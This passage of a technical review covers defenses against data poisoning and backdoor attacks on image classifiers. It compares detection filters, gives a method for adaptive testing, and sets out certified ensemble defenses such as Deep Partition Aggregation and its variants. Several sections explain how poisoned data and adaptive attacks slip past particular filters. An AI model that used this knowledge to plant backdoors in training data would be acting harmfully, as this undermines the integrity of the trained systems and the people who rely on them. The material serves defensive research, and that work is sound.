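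| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 83.4% / 0.2% | 17.2% / 0.8% | 56.0% / 0.1% |
| PSBD | 90.4% / 21.5% | 9.6% / 1.2% | 3.0% / 3.6% |
| Confusion Training | 0.0% / 5.6% | 98.6% / 0.4% | 85.0% / 3.9% |
| AGPD | 97.0% / 0.2% | 94.2% / 1.1% | 97.7% / 33.4% |
| SCR | 98.6% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 0.6% | 98.7% / 0.3% |

The attack defeats many detectors, but not all. SPECTRE did poorly on two of the three datasets even though Yang and colleagues gave it the poisoned class and the number of poisoned images to look for. AGPD found nearly all the poison on all three datasets, but on Tiny ImageNet it also discarded a third of the clean images. Confusion Training found none of the poison on CIFAR-10 and almost all of it on CIFAR-100, so testing it on only one of these datasets would have misled a defender about the other.

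Closing the gap in one set of features evidently doesn't remove every sign of the poison. But Adap-Blend is older than PSBD, AGPD and SCR, so its designers could not have prepared for them. The detection rates in the table measure how well these detectors do against an attack aimed at older filters.

Attackers can also combine several of these tricks. *TED-LaST* (2025) notes that the same trick works with many types of poisoned data, but some defenses were designed to counter only one trick. A defender should therefore also test combinations.

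### SCR and the failures of other detectors

SCR starts with a preliminary model trained on the suspect data and 30 verified clean images per class. For an image with features *h*, it finds the weighted average of the clean features from the same class that comes closest to *h*, and subtracts it:

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ, where αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

Here hⱼ are the features of the clean images and αⱼ are their weights. The residual *r* is the part of the image's features that the clean images cannot reproduce.

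An unusual clean image can also leave a large residual, so SCR looks for a direction that many residuals in a class share. It flags classes where this shared shift is far stronger than in the others. Within those classes, it removes images whose residuals extend past a threshold in the shared direction, and it sets that threshold using the clean images. SCR may therefore find coordinated poison more easily, even though coordination helped the poison pass Koh and colleagues' detectors.

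On each of three datasets, SCR removed an average of more than 99.7% of the poison and at most 2% of the clean images. The next best averages were 86% on CIFAR-10 (SPECTRE), 69% on CIFAR-100 (SAM-Beatrix) and 87% on Tiny ImageNet (Confusion Training). On every dataset, each of the eight other detectors missed more than a fifth of the poison in at least one attack.

In some of these failures, the filter removed none of the poison. BAAT is a clean-label attack that uses an attribute of the image as its trigger. On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training removed all of BAAT's poison and AGPD removed none. On Tiny ImageNet, Confusion Training removed none, while AGPD removed 97% of the poison along with 37% of the clean images. FLARE, which searches several layers of the network for suspicious features, removed all the poison of one CIFAR-10 attack, but against another it removed under 1% of the poison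 and half of the clean images.

Yang and colleagues also retrained models after filtering. On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 0.5% after SCR, but 94% when they instead removed the same number of images from each class at random, so the smaller training set alone does not explain why the attack failed. Overall accuracy after SCR was 94.6%, close to the 94.9% from removing exactly the poisoned images. The gap was larger in the attacked class, where accuracy was 93.0% instead of 95.3%.

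These are strong results, but they come from SCR's own developers and depend on two conditions. The defender needs 300 verified images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. SCR also assumes that the attacker targets a single class, because it flags a class that stands out from the rest. When Yang and colleagues skipped the flagging step and filtered every class, SCR removed 47% to 63% of the clean images. Poisoning many classes might make it hard for any of them to stand out, and Yang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

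A separate test used an adaptive attack designed to defeat SCR. The averages above exclude this attack and cover only the twelve others, which all predate SCR.

### How to run an adaptive test

A defender can test a filter in five steps:

1. State what the attacker knows and can change. Start with an attacker who knows the filter, its threshold, the model and the training procedure, then repeat the test with less knowledge. Fix the number of poisoned samples, and say whether their labels must look correct.
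2. Attack the filter itself. Look for poison that does harm and also gets a low suspicion score from the exact filter in use. First confirm that the attack works when there is no filter, since the failure of a weak attack is no credit to the filter.
3. Run the whole filter on the mixed data. If the filter computes averages or trains a preliminary model, it must do so with the poison present, as it would in practice.
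4. Retrain from scratch on everything that survives, and do so several times. Geiping and colleagues used ten random choices of target and poison and trained eight new models for each CIFAR-10 case, because the same poison can work on one model and fail on another.
5. Measure the true and false positive rates, attack success, overall accuracy and accuracy in each class. Compare these with what happens when the defender removes nothing, removes the same number of samples at random, and removes exactly the poisoned samples.

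For the second step, a tester can begin with the assumption behind the filter. HARVEY relies on a model learning a backdoor more easily than ordinary images, so the tester should try a backdoor that is slow to learn. RPP relies on a trigger still working when noise is added, so the tester should try a trigger that noise disrupts. For SAGE, the obvious test is a kind of poison that doesn't resemble the confirmed examples, and for SCR it is an attack on several classes.

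Both the detection rate and the attack's success rate matter because either can mislead without the other. A filter with a high detection rate can still leave enough poison for the attack to work, as Lin and colleagues' 18-image backdoor suggests. Conversely, a filter that detects no poison can still protect the model if evading it forces the attacker to make the trigger so weak that the backdoor rarely works.

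The comparison with perfect removal is useful because attack success may not fall to zero even when no poisoned images remain. Models misclassify some test images as the attacker's class even without poisoning. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the attack success rate was still 1.1% after they removed every poisoned image.

### The case for filters

The same experiments also offer some evidence for filtering. Koh and colleagues had to develop new attacks because none of the existing ones they tried could evade their detectors. An earlier attack reached only 10% error on Enron because the loss detector caught much of its poison, while the improved version reached 24%. Without a limit on how far points can be from their class centroid, an attacker could change the model almost arbitrarily.

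A filter can also be enough on an easy task. When Koh and colleagues tested one of the new attacks on the handwritten digits with 1% poison, it raised the error to 4% without the slab rule, but hardly above the clean level of 0.7% with it.

Attackers also have to guess details of training that the defender can change. Koh and colleagues kept their poison fixed but changed how the defender trained, using either a single pass over the data or a different loss function. The attacks still worked against four of the detectors, but the loss detector now greatly reduced the damage. So a small difference between the model the attacker expects and the one the defender trains can expose the poison.

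How much a filter hinders an attacker depends on whether the attacker has to invent a way around it. Inventing an attack that passes five detectors took original research, but running it takes little computing time. One of the three attacks needed 286 minutes to reach 17% error on Enron, while another needed 27 seconds on two processor cores. Koh and colleagues also published their code. A filter can stop people who reuse old attacks, and it may delay a skilled attacker, but the delay shrinks once someone publishes a method for evading the filter.

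### What a defender may conclude from a passed test

If a filter passes, the defender can conclude that the tested attacks failed against it on this data and model, given the stated attacker knowledge and number of poisoned samples. This is much stronger evidence than a detection rate on old attacks, especially if the testers had full knowledge of the filter and tried hard to break it. It does not prove that the filter is secure, because the testers may have missed a better attack, and a single successful attack is enough to prove a filter vulnerable.

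The number of runs also matters. If a targeted attack fails in all 20 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 runs without a success, which is feasible for small image models but not for large ones.

Even a careful test can become outdated quickly. Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 attack on the film reviews caused 23% error. A year later, Koh and colleagues caused 29% error with the same share of poison, against practical detectors instead of an idealized one. The two setups differ somewhat, but a defender who took 23% as the worst case would have underestimated the risk.

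## Training models on separate data and taking a vote

The certificate from a vote holds however well the attacker designed the poison, whereas passing a test does not prove that a filter is secure. However, the certificate often covers only a small number of poisoned examples, and its proof depends on a strict training procedure.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

DPA works with any training algorithm. The defender chooses a number of partitions *k* and a hash function *h* that turns each sample into a whole number, and then does the following:

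1. Put each sample *t* into the partition numbered by the remainder when h(t) is divided by *k*.
2. Sort the samples within each partition by a fixed rule, so that the order in which they arrived makes no difference.
3. Train one base model on each partition alone, with a fixed random seed.
4. Give the input *x* to all *k* models and count the votes for each class.
5. Return the class with the most votes. If classes tie, return the one with the lowest number.

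For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. If an image's pixels add up to 1,234,567 and *k* is 50, the remainder is 17, so the image goes into partition 17.

The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If the defender instead assigned images to partitions in turn, an attacker who inserted one image at the front would shift every later image into the next partition, changing the training data of all 50 models. With the pixel sum, the new image changes only the partition it goes into. An attacker who knows the hash can still choose where each poisoned image goes by adjusting a few pixels, but this doesn't weaken the proof, which already assumes that the attacker picks the worst possible partitions.

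Training must also be deterministic, so that the same partition always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi use the partition's number as the random seed. Each model then has a different seed, which makes the models less likely to share mistakes.

No other information may pass between partitions either. Levine and Feizi found that some code they had adopted rescaled each image with constants computed from the whole training set. One poisoned image could have changed those constants and so slightly affected every model. They fixed this by computing the constants separately for each partition.

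### The certificate and its proof

Let *c* be the winning class, n(c) its number of votes, and c′ any other class. The certificate ρ is half the gap between the winner and its nearest rival, adjusted for ties and rounded down:

ρ = ⌊(n(c) − max over c′ of [n(c′) + e(c′)]) / 2⌋

Here e(c′) is 1 if c′ has a lower number than *c*, and 0 otherwise. A rival with a lower number wins ties, so the formula counts one extra vote for it.

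The certificate is proved by comparing the original dataset with one that differs from it by at most ρ insertions and deletions. Each inserted or deleted sample belongs to exactly one partition, so at most ρ partitions differ. Because training is deterministic, the models trained on the other partitions are identical, so at most ρ votes can change. In the worst case, *c* loses ρ votes and a rival *c*′ gains all of them, which reduces the gap by 2ρ. The formula ensures that 2ρ is at most n(c) − n(c′) − e(c′) for every rival. After the attack, *c* is therefore at least one vote ahead of every rival that would win a tie and at least level with the others, so it still wins.

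Suppose that 50 models classify an image, with 32 votes for class 3, 10 for class 1 and 8 for class 5. Class 1 would win a tie against class 3, so the calculation gives it one extra vote, for a total of 11. Half of 32 − 11 is 10.5, which rounds down to a certificate of 10. Ten insertions or deletions can narrow the vote to 22 against 20 at most. An eleventh can make it 21 against 21, and class 1 then wins the tie.

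If classes 1 and 5 swapped votes, the nearest rival would be class 5, which loses ties to class 3. The certificate would then be 11.

Because an altered sample counts as two changes, a certificate of 10 covers only five altered images.

The proof works in both directions, so the defender doesn't need to have seen the clean data. The tally of 32, 10 and 8 might have come from data that an attacker had already poisoned. If the attacker made at most 10 changes, the clean data would have given the same answer.

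Even a unanimous vote cannot have a certificate above k/2, which is a serious limit when the data are too sparse to split into many partitions. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks of linked items, where an attacker may corrupt both the labels and the links. The data could be split into only about 10 partitions, and the vote had hardly any usable certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

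### The first results

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), and a German dataset of road signs in 43 classes. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote was still correct and certified for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Partitions (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
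| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |

Classifying the digits is unusually easy. With 3,000 partitions, each model learned from about 20 images and was right only half the time, yet the vote was right 93% of the time. A vote can be much more accurate than the individual models when their wrong answers are spread over many classes. On CIFAR-10, the models too often gave the same wrong answer, and accuracy fell quickly as *k* grew. The nine certified changes there amount to 0.018% of the training set.

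The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every base model can learn its features from all of them and use only the labels in its own partition. The defender can also assign images to partitions without looking at the labels, so a flipped label affects only one partition. With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, this version was 89.02% accurate and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels. With 50 partitions, it certified half of them against 25, the most that 50 votes allow, so the number of models limited the certificate more than disagreement among them did.

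### Bagging

Statisticians have long used bagging, which trains models on random subsets of the data and combines their answers, to raise accuracy. Large subsets work best for this, and Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to give each model half of the data. Subsets that large would make a robustness certificate useless, because one poisoned sample would be in the training data of half of the models.

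With small subsets, bagging has a certificate of its own, as Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved. Each model trains on *s* samples drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of *n*. If an attacker alters *r* samples, one draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, and all *s* draws miss them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. Only the other subsets can produce a different model. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a model trained on a random clean subset gives the most common answer and the second most common one. The prediction stays the same as long as

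p₁ − p₂ > 2 · (1 − (1 − r/n)^s)

If 100 of the 60,000 digit images are altered and each subset holds 100 images, about 15% of subsets contain an altered image. The most common answer therefore needs a lead of about 31 percentage points to be certified. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models this way and found that the predictions for 91.1% of the test digits were both correct and certified against 100 changes of any kind.

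An advantage of bagging is that it counts an altered sample once, while DPA counts it twice, as a deletion and an insertion. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report that DPA with 1,200 partitions certified 92.1% of the digits against 100 insertions or deletions, but only 86.5% against 200, which is equivalent to 100 alterations. On this dataset, bagging therefore seems to have done better than DPA against alterations and about equally well against insertions. Bagging also works with randomized training algorithms.

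Nobody can train a model on every possible subset, so the defender has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from a limited number of models and allow for the error. As a result, the certificate holds only with high probability. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that DPA certifies more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned samples, with no chance of error. They report less than 40% for certificates based on random subsets, with an error rate of 0.1%, though those certificates cover a somewhat broader attack. These error probabilities also add up as a public service answers new queries.

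A defender might try to avoid the estimate by drawing the subsets once and using the models trained on them as the final ensemble. By chance, some samples will then be in more subsets than others, and an attacker can alter those first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* that the certificate must fail once a few such samples together appear in the training data of more than half of the models.

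Their remedy, hash bagging, replaces the random draws with several hash functions. Suppose a defender wants 100 models with about 1,000 images each from a set of 50,000. One hash function divides all the images into 50 groups, and a second divides them into another 50. An inserted image enters one group in each division and reaches 2 of the 100 models, the same 2% share as in DPA with 50 partitions. The defender can choose the number of models and the size of their training sets separately, and the certificate is exact again.

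Chen and colleagues also certified the whole test set together. DPA certifies each test image separately, as if the attacker could prepare a new poisoned dataset for each one, but a real attacker has to use the same poisoned dataset for every image. Suppose an attacker can change either of two correct predictions but never both at once. Neither prediction can be certified on its own, yet at least one will always be correct. Chen and colleagues account for this by computing the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned dataset could change. The exact calculation is too slow for large test sets, so they split the set into small groups and add up the worst case for each. The total may slightly overstate how many predictions an attacker could change, but it never understates it.

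The two ways of counting give nearly the same result for very small attacks. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 partitions and one sample changed, Wang and colleagues certified 67.9% of the images when counting them separately and 68.8% when counting them together.

### Finite Aggregation

Wang and colleagues found a way to get a stronger guarantee from the same vote count by training several models on each sample. Their method, Finite Aggregation, hashes the data into *kd* small partitions, copies each one into *d* of *kd* training sets, and trains a model on each set. If *k* is 50 and *d* is 16, there are 800 partitions and 800 models. Each model still trains on a fiftieth of the data, and each sample is still used by a fiftieth of the models.

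The improvement comes from counting more precisely how many votes a poisoned sample can shift. For each model it affects, the sample can reduce the leader's gap over a rival by two votes if the model voted for the leader, by one if it voted for a third class, and by none if it already voted for the rival. An attacker on DPA can nearly always find partitions whose single model voted for the leader, but getting the full two-vote reduction from every affected model in Finite Aggregation would require groups of 16 models that all voted for the leader.

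If the earlier tally is scaled up to 800 models, class 3 gets 512 votes, class 1 gets 160 and class 5 gets 128. The lead is 351 after the adjustment for ties. If every poisoned sample could reduce that lead by 32 votes, the certificate would still be 10, because 11 samples could reduce it by 352. But if no group of 16 models is unanimous for class 3, each sample can reduce the lead by at most 31. Eleven samples then reduce it by at most 341, so the certificate rises to 11.

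Gains of about this size are typical. With these settings on CIFAR-10, 23% of the test images got a larger certificate, by one sample on average. With *d* raised to 32, 50.3% of images were certified against 10 changes, compared with 46.4% under DPA. Clean accuracy was the same, but this required 1,600 models instead of 50.

### Run-Off Election

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the vote itself by adding a second round between the two leading classes. Every model already computes a score for each class, so in the second round it votes for whichever of the two has the higher score. In the tally of 32, 10 and 8, this lets the eight models that chose class 5 affect the contest between classes 3 and 1, which they don't in a single round.

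If six of the eight models score class 3 above class 1, the second round ends 38 to 12. An attacker needs 13 changes to produce a tie, which class 1 wins, so the certificate for this round rises from 10 to 12. If the eight split evenly, the result is 36 to 14 and the certificate stays at 10. If only three score class 3 higher, it falls to 9. The method therefore helps when most of the models that voted for neither class score the leading class above the runner-up.

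The full certificate also has to cover attacks that eliminate class 3 in the first round, by raising two rivals above it, or that bring a different opponent into the second. In the 38 to 12 case, eliminating class 3 in the first round would take 16 changes. The certificate remains 12 as long as no other opponent could beat class 3 with fewer changes than the current one.

The run-off requires no extra training. For CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions, Rezaei and colleagues trained DPA's models in about 3 hours on one graphics card, while Finite Aggregation with *d* = 16 took 47 hours. The run-off slightly lowers clean accuracy because its second round relies on scores from models that may have misclassified the image.

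Rezaei and colleagues also tested the run-off with Finite Aggregation and with a boosted DPA. The boosted version trains several models on each partition with different seeds and averages their scores into one vote. This makes each vote less noisy without increasing the number of votes a poisoned example can affect. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that were both correctly classified and certified, with *k* = 50.

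| Method | Models | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.6% | 48.9% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 37.1% | 22.1% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

For larger attacks, a defender who can train 800 models gets better results from using them to make the votes steadier than from training them on overlapping data. Rezaei and colleagues report a far larger gain with 1,600 models: boosted DPA with a run-off certified 47.6% of the images against 20 changes. This gain is hard to explain, since the same doubling on the road signs improved the results by less than half a percentage point, and the 47.6% needs independent confirmation.

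### How much one bad label can do

DPA's certificate relies on the pessimistic assumption that a single bad sample gives the attacker full control of the model that trains on it. That may be close to the truth for a model with 20 training images, but it is much less likely for one with 5,000.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, replaced the assumption with a calculation for label-flipping attacks. Their method, EnsembleCert, starts from the smallest number of label flips in each partition that would make its model predict each possible class. It then finds the combination of vote changes that alters the ensemble's result with the fewest total flips.

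Suppose 10 models vote, eight for class 3 and two for class 1. An attacker has to convert three models to reach a tie, which class 1 wins, so the ordinary certificate is 2. If each conversion takes at least 20 flipped labels, the attack needs at least 60 flips and the certificate is 59.

The hard part is finding the number of flips for each model. A second method, ScaLabelCert, does this for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of classifier known as a kernel method. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, and with training that strongly limits the influence of individual samples, the prediction for an input *x* is the sign of

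Σ yᵢ · Q(xᵢ, x)

Here yᵢ is the label of training sample xᵢ, and Q measures how strongly training on that sample affects the output for *x*. The attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most to the current answer. If five samples contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and −3, the sum is 7. Flipping the first label reduces it to 1, and then flipping the second reduces it to −5, so changing this prediction takes two flips. With more than two classes, the exact number of flips for each class is hard to compute, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds that are nearly equal in their tests.

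On CIFAR-10 with 10 partitions, EnsembleCert's median certificate was 219 flipped labels. The ordinary certificate assumes that one flip can control a model, so it cannot exceed five flips with 10 models. Dividing the same data into 1,000 partitions reduced EnsembleCert's median to 173. On MNIST, its median fell from 356 flips with 12 partitions to 82 with 1,200. As partitions shrink, one flip really can control a model, so EnsembleCert's result approaches the ordinary certificate.

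Some single models did better than any voting ensemble. When telling handwritten 1s from 7s, one model trained on all the data kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore ask whether partitioning the data sometimes makes a robust model less robust.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that 10 partitions did better than 1,000 with their own strongly regularized models, but more partitions helped when the models were less regularized. Their figures therefore don't show that a defender should always use few partitions. With 1,000 partitions, Levine and Feizi had certified half of all CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flips. That is well above the median of 219 from Mohgaonkar and colleagues, which is also an easier standard because it covers only correctly classified images.

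The results are also exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones, and they cover only flipped labels. An inserted image can contain anything, so it may affect a model more than a wrong label on an ordinary image. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) also describes its certificates for generated text as conservative, but it remains unclear how loose the assumption is for inserted samples.

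### The limits of a certificate

A wrong answer can also have a large certificate, since a vote preserves mistakes that its models share. If 45 of 50 models trained on clean data mistake a faded stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate is at least 19. The certified accuracies above therefore count only images that the vote also classified correctly. In practice, the defender sees the tally but not the true label, so they cannot tell a certified mistake from a certified right answer.

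The certified number may also be far below the size of a real attack. Several of the CIFAR-10 attacks in the earlier tests used 250 to 500 poisoned images, while DPA certified half of the test images against nine. To certify a prediction against 250 insertions, a defender would need at least 500 models that all agreed, each trained on about 100 images.

A certificate also doesn't cover tampering with the input. It compares two training sets on the same input, so a certificate for a clean photograph of a stop sign does not apply to a photograph of the same sign with a square stuck on it. The second photograph has its own vote tally and its own certificate, which can guarantee that poisoned data did not change the answer but cannot rule out that the square did.

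## Choosing how many models to train

A vote among *k* models cannot certify more than k/2 changes, so protection against larger attacks requires more partitions. But each base model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes. If the models become too weak, their predictions stop agreeing and the certificates shrink too.

### How the certificate changes with k

Ignoring ties, the certificate is about k · g / 2, where *g* is the leading class's margin over the runner-up as a share of all votes. If the two classes have 60% and 20% of the votes, *g* is 0.4, so the certificate is 10 with 50 models and 50 with 250. But *g* usually falls as *k* rises.

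The table shows Levine and Feizi's 2020 results for different values of *k*. The certified changes are again the number at which the vote was still correct and certified for half of the test images. The training times are totals for all the models on one graphics card.

| Dataset | k | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
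| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | 5.0 hours |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

On CIFAR-10, a certificate of 9 with 50 partitions corresponds to a margin of about 36% of the votes, while a certificate of 5 with 250 partitions corresponds to only about 4%. The certificate fell because the margin shrank ninefold while the number of models grew only fivefold. With 1,000 partitions, the vote was wrong on more than half of the images, so fewer than half could be certified against any poisoning.

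On the easier handwritten digits, going from 1,200 partitions to 3,000 cut the margin from about 75% to 34%, but the certificate still rose.

These figures are for a typical image, and a larger *k* can still help with easy ones. Defending against 40 inserted images takes at least 80 partitions, and with that many, the vote will get more of the difficult images wrong.

The best *k* also depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can change only labels, the models can share their features, and accuracy hardly falls as *k* grows. Going from 50 to 250 partitions of CIFAR-10 raised Levine and Feizi's certificate from 25 flipped labels to 124 and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 label flips with a single model, whereas a certificate based only on the vote counts of 1,000 models cannot exceed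 500 flips.

### The ImageNet experiment

In 2023, Wang and Feizi tested DPA on all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the first guess is right, and top-100 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among the first 100 guesses. In the top-100 vote, each model votes for its 100 best guesses.

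| k | Images per model | Vote, top-1 | One model, top-1 | Vote, top-100 | One model, top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | – | 52.53% | – | 97.03% |
| 3 | about 427,000 | 35.92% | 32.88% | 92.70% | 90.92% |
| 4 | about 320,000 | 32.06% | 24.02% | 91.95% | 85.71% |
| 7 | about 183,000 | 25.96% | 18.56% | 88.72% | 81.20% |
| 9 | about 142,000 | 23.57% | 15.40% | 86.85% | 77.33% |
| 16 | about 80,000 | 18.29% | 10.93% | 83.17% | 72.27% |

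Top-1 accuracy fell by almost 17 percentage points with only three partitions, a very bad trade because three models can certify at most one change. Top-100 accuracy fell by only about 14 points even at *k* = 16. Wang and Feizi treat the two measures as a hard and an easy task on the same data, and conclude that voting can suit large datasets if the task is coarse enough. But top-100 accuracy is a loose standard, since 100 random guesses would include the right class 10% of the time. A real task with a few broad categories might give different results.

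Most of the loss seems to come from having less data. Wang and Feizi also made the base models narrower to save computing time, but this probably had little effect. At *k* = 4 the networks had half the usual width, and one network of that width reached 50.72% when trained on all the images but only 24.02% when trained on a quarter of them. Short training may also have contributed, because 20 passes over a sixteenth of the data give a model only a sixteenth as many learning steps as 20 passes over all of it.

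This still appears to be the largest published test of DPA on images. Two papers from 2026 used small datasets. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses DPA as a baseline, with 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) also used CIFAR-10 in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*. Newer networks may need fewer images to learn ImageNet than Wang and Feizi's networks did, which would allow more partitions, but someone would have to test this.

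### Training one small model first

Let *N* be the size of the training set and *n* the number of samples a model needs to come close to the accuracy the defender wants. Wang and Feizi call *N*/*n* the data-to-complexity ratio and use it to estimate the largest usable number of partitions, *k*. Splitting the training set into *N*/*n* partitions gives each model *n* samples, which is just enough.

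The defender can find *n* without training a whole ensemble. To check whether a given *k* is reasonable, the defender only needs to train one model on 1/*k* of the data and see whether its accuracy is acceptable. At *k* = 16 on ImageNet, this took 0.2 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for training all 16 models.

For example, suppose a defender wants 85% top-100 accuracy. One model reaches 85.71% when trained on a quarter of the images but only 81.20% on a seventh, so the test suggests four partitions. But the vote is more accurate than a single model and still reaches 86.85% with nine partitions. Wang and Feizi accept this pessimism because, on ImageNet, voting improved accuracy relatively little in the cases where the vote was accurate.

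The test is far too pessimistic on some data. It would have ruled out splitting the handwritten digits into 3,000 partitions, even though the models' vote was 93% accurate when single models were right only half the time.

If the result is close, the defender can train perhaps ten models on different partitions and let them vote on labeled test images. The votes give a rough estimate of the margin *g*, and so of the full ensemble's certificate. Ten votes give a poor estimate for any one image, but over a whole test set they should show whether the typical margin is closer to 40% or 4%.

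### Training and running costs

Training *k* full-size models takes about as much computation as training one on all the data, because each is trained on only 1/*k* of it. Answering a query takes *k* times as much computation, because every model has to process it.

To reduce the computation needed for training and for answering queries, Wang and Feizi divided the width of each layer by √k. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so each narrower model should need about 1/k as much per image. In theory, all *k* models together would answer a query with as little computation as the original model, and training would take 1/k as long.

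The savings were smaller in practice. On one graphics card, training took 5.3 hours for the single model, 3.7 hours for three models and 2.9 hours for 16, whereas the theory predicts 20 minutes for 16. Classifying the 50,000 test images in batches of 128 took 14.8 seconds for the single model, 28.9 seconds for three models and 119.4 seconds for 16. With batches of 512, the single model took 13.6 seconds and 16 models took 77.9. Wang and Feizi explain that the computation in some parts of the network, such as the last layer with its 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width, so these parts account for most of the computation in very narrow networks. A task with fewer classes should come closer to the theoretical savings.

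At these speeds, the extra time spent on voting equals the time saved in training once the ensemble has classified 4 to 7 million images. A busy service would reach that number quickly. The extra time is a bigger problem for a language model, because the whole ensemble has to run for every token.

Training many small models also adds overhead, because each run takes time to start however little data it uses. This is why Levine and Feizi's total training time on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.2 to 5 hours. Losada and colleagues measured electricity use on a desktop computer and found that DPA used over 200 watt-hours more with 500 partitions than with 15, an increase of more than 10%. The larger drawback was accuracy, which fell from about 80% with 15 partitions to about 50% with 500.

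### Protection beyond the certificate

With 16 models, the certificate can cover at most eight changes, but Wang and Feizi found that the vote could withstand thousands of poisoned images. They put a black square in the middle of randomly chosen training images and relabeled those images as class 0. They then added the square to every test image and counted how often the vote returned class 0.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Single model | k = 4 | k = 9 | k = 16 |
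|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 56.86% | 50.64% | 22.51% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 64 | 85.22% | 78.34% | 64.57% | 56.71% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 92.21% | 88.70% | 83.50% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.49% | 99.08% | 98.92% | 99.00% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 4.48% | 0.96% | 0.35% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 66.90% | 16.93% | 2.13% |

When 1,281 poisoned images are divided among 16 partitions, each model gets about 80, which is 0.1% of its data, the same share as in the full dataset. But 80 examples were apparently too few to teach a model that a single black pixel means class 0. The model can fit those images without learning a rule that works on new ones, which is why Wang and Feizi call the effect poisoning overfitting.

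The large square is much easier to learn. On the full dataset, 32 poisoned examples gave a 70% success rate, so 80 per partition are plenty, and attack success stays at 99.00%. Splitting the data helps against this trigger only when there are very few poisoned images. With 32 in total, each of the 16 models gets about two, and success falls to 22.51%.

That is still high for two poisoned images per model, and voting may be part of the reason. Models that are right only 11% of the time scatter their votes over many classes, so a few votes for class 0 may be enough to win. Class 0 also wins every tie because it has the lowest number. This probably explains why voting slightly raised the success of the one-pixel attack with only 32 poisoned images, from 0.12% with one model to 0.24% with 16. Both effects should be weaker on a task where the base models mostly agree.

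Wang and Feizi deliberately chose attacks that use visible patches and wrong labels. A filter, or a person who checks the labels, can easily find the poisoned images, so these attacks are weak against such defenses. They are a hard test for voting without filtering, because the attacker doesn't need to hide the poison and can use the trigger that models learn most easily. For clean-label attacks, Wang and Feizi cite a 2022 benchmark in which DPA and Finite Aggregation did fairly well compared with other defenses.

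### When poisoning overfitting can be relied on

Poisoning overfitting depends on both the attack and the training method, so a defender has to test for it. They can use the small model from the accuracy test again. The defender plants a known backdoor in 1/k of the data, at the percentage they fear in the full dataset, and measures how often the backdoor works. If the backdoor works as well as it does on the full dataset, voting will add little protection beyond the certificate.

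Losada and colleagues chose *k* by a similar method, but with whole ensembles. They poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10, tried different numbers of partitions, and chose 15 as the best balance between accuracy and attack success. With 15 models, the ensemble misclassified under 1% of the targeted images when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, and 28% when 40% was poisoned. The certificate would cover at most seven changed images, far fewer than the 7,500 that make up 15% of the dataset. The result may not carry over to other attacks, since they tuned *k* against this one.

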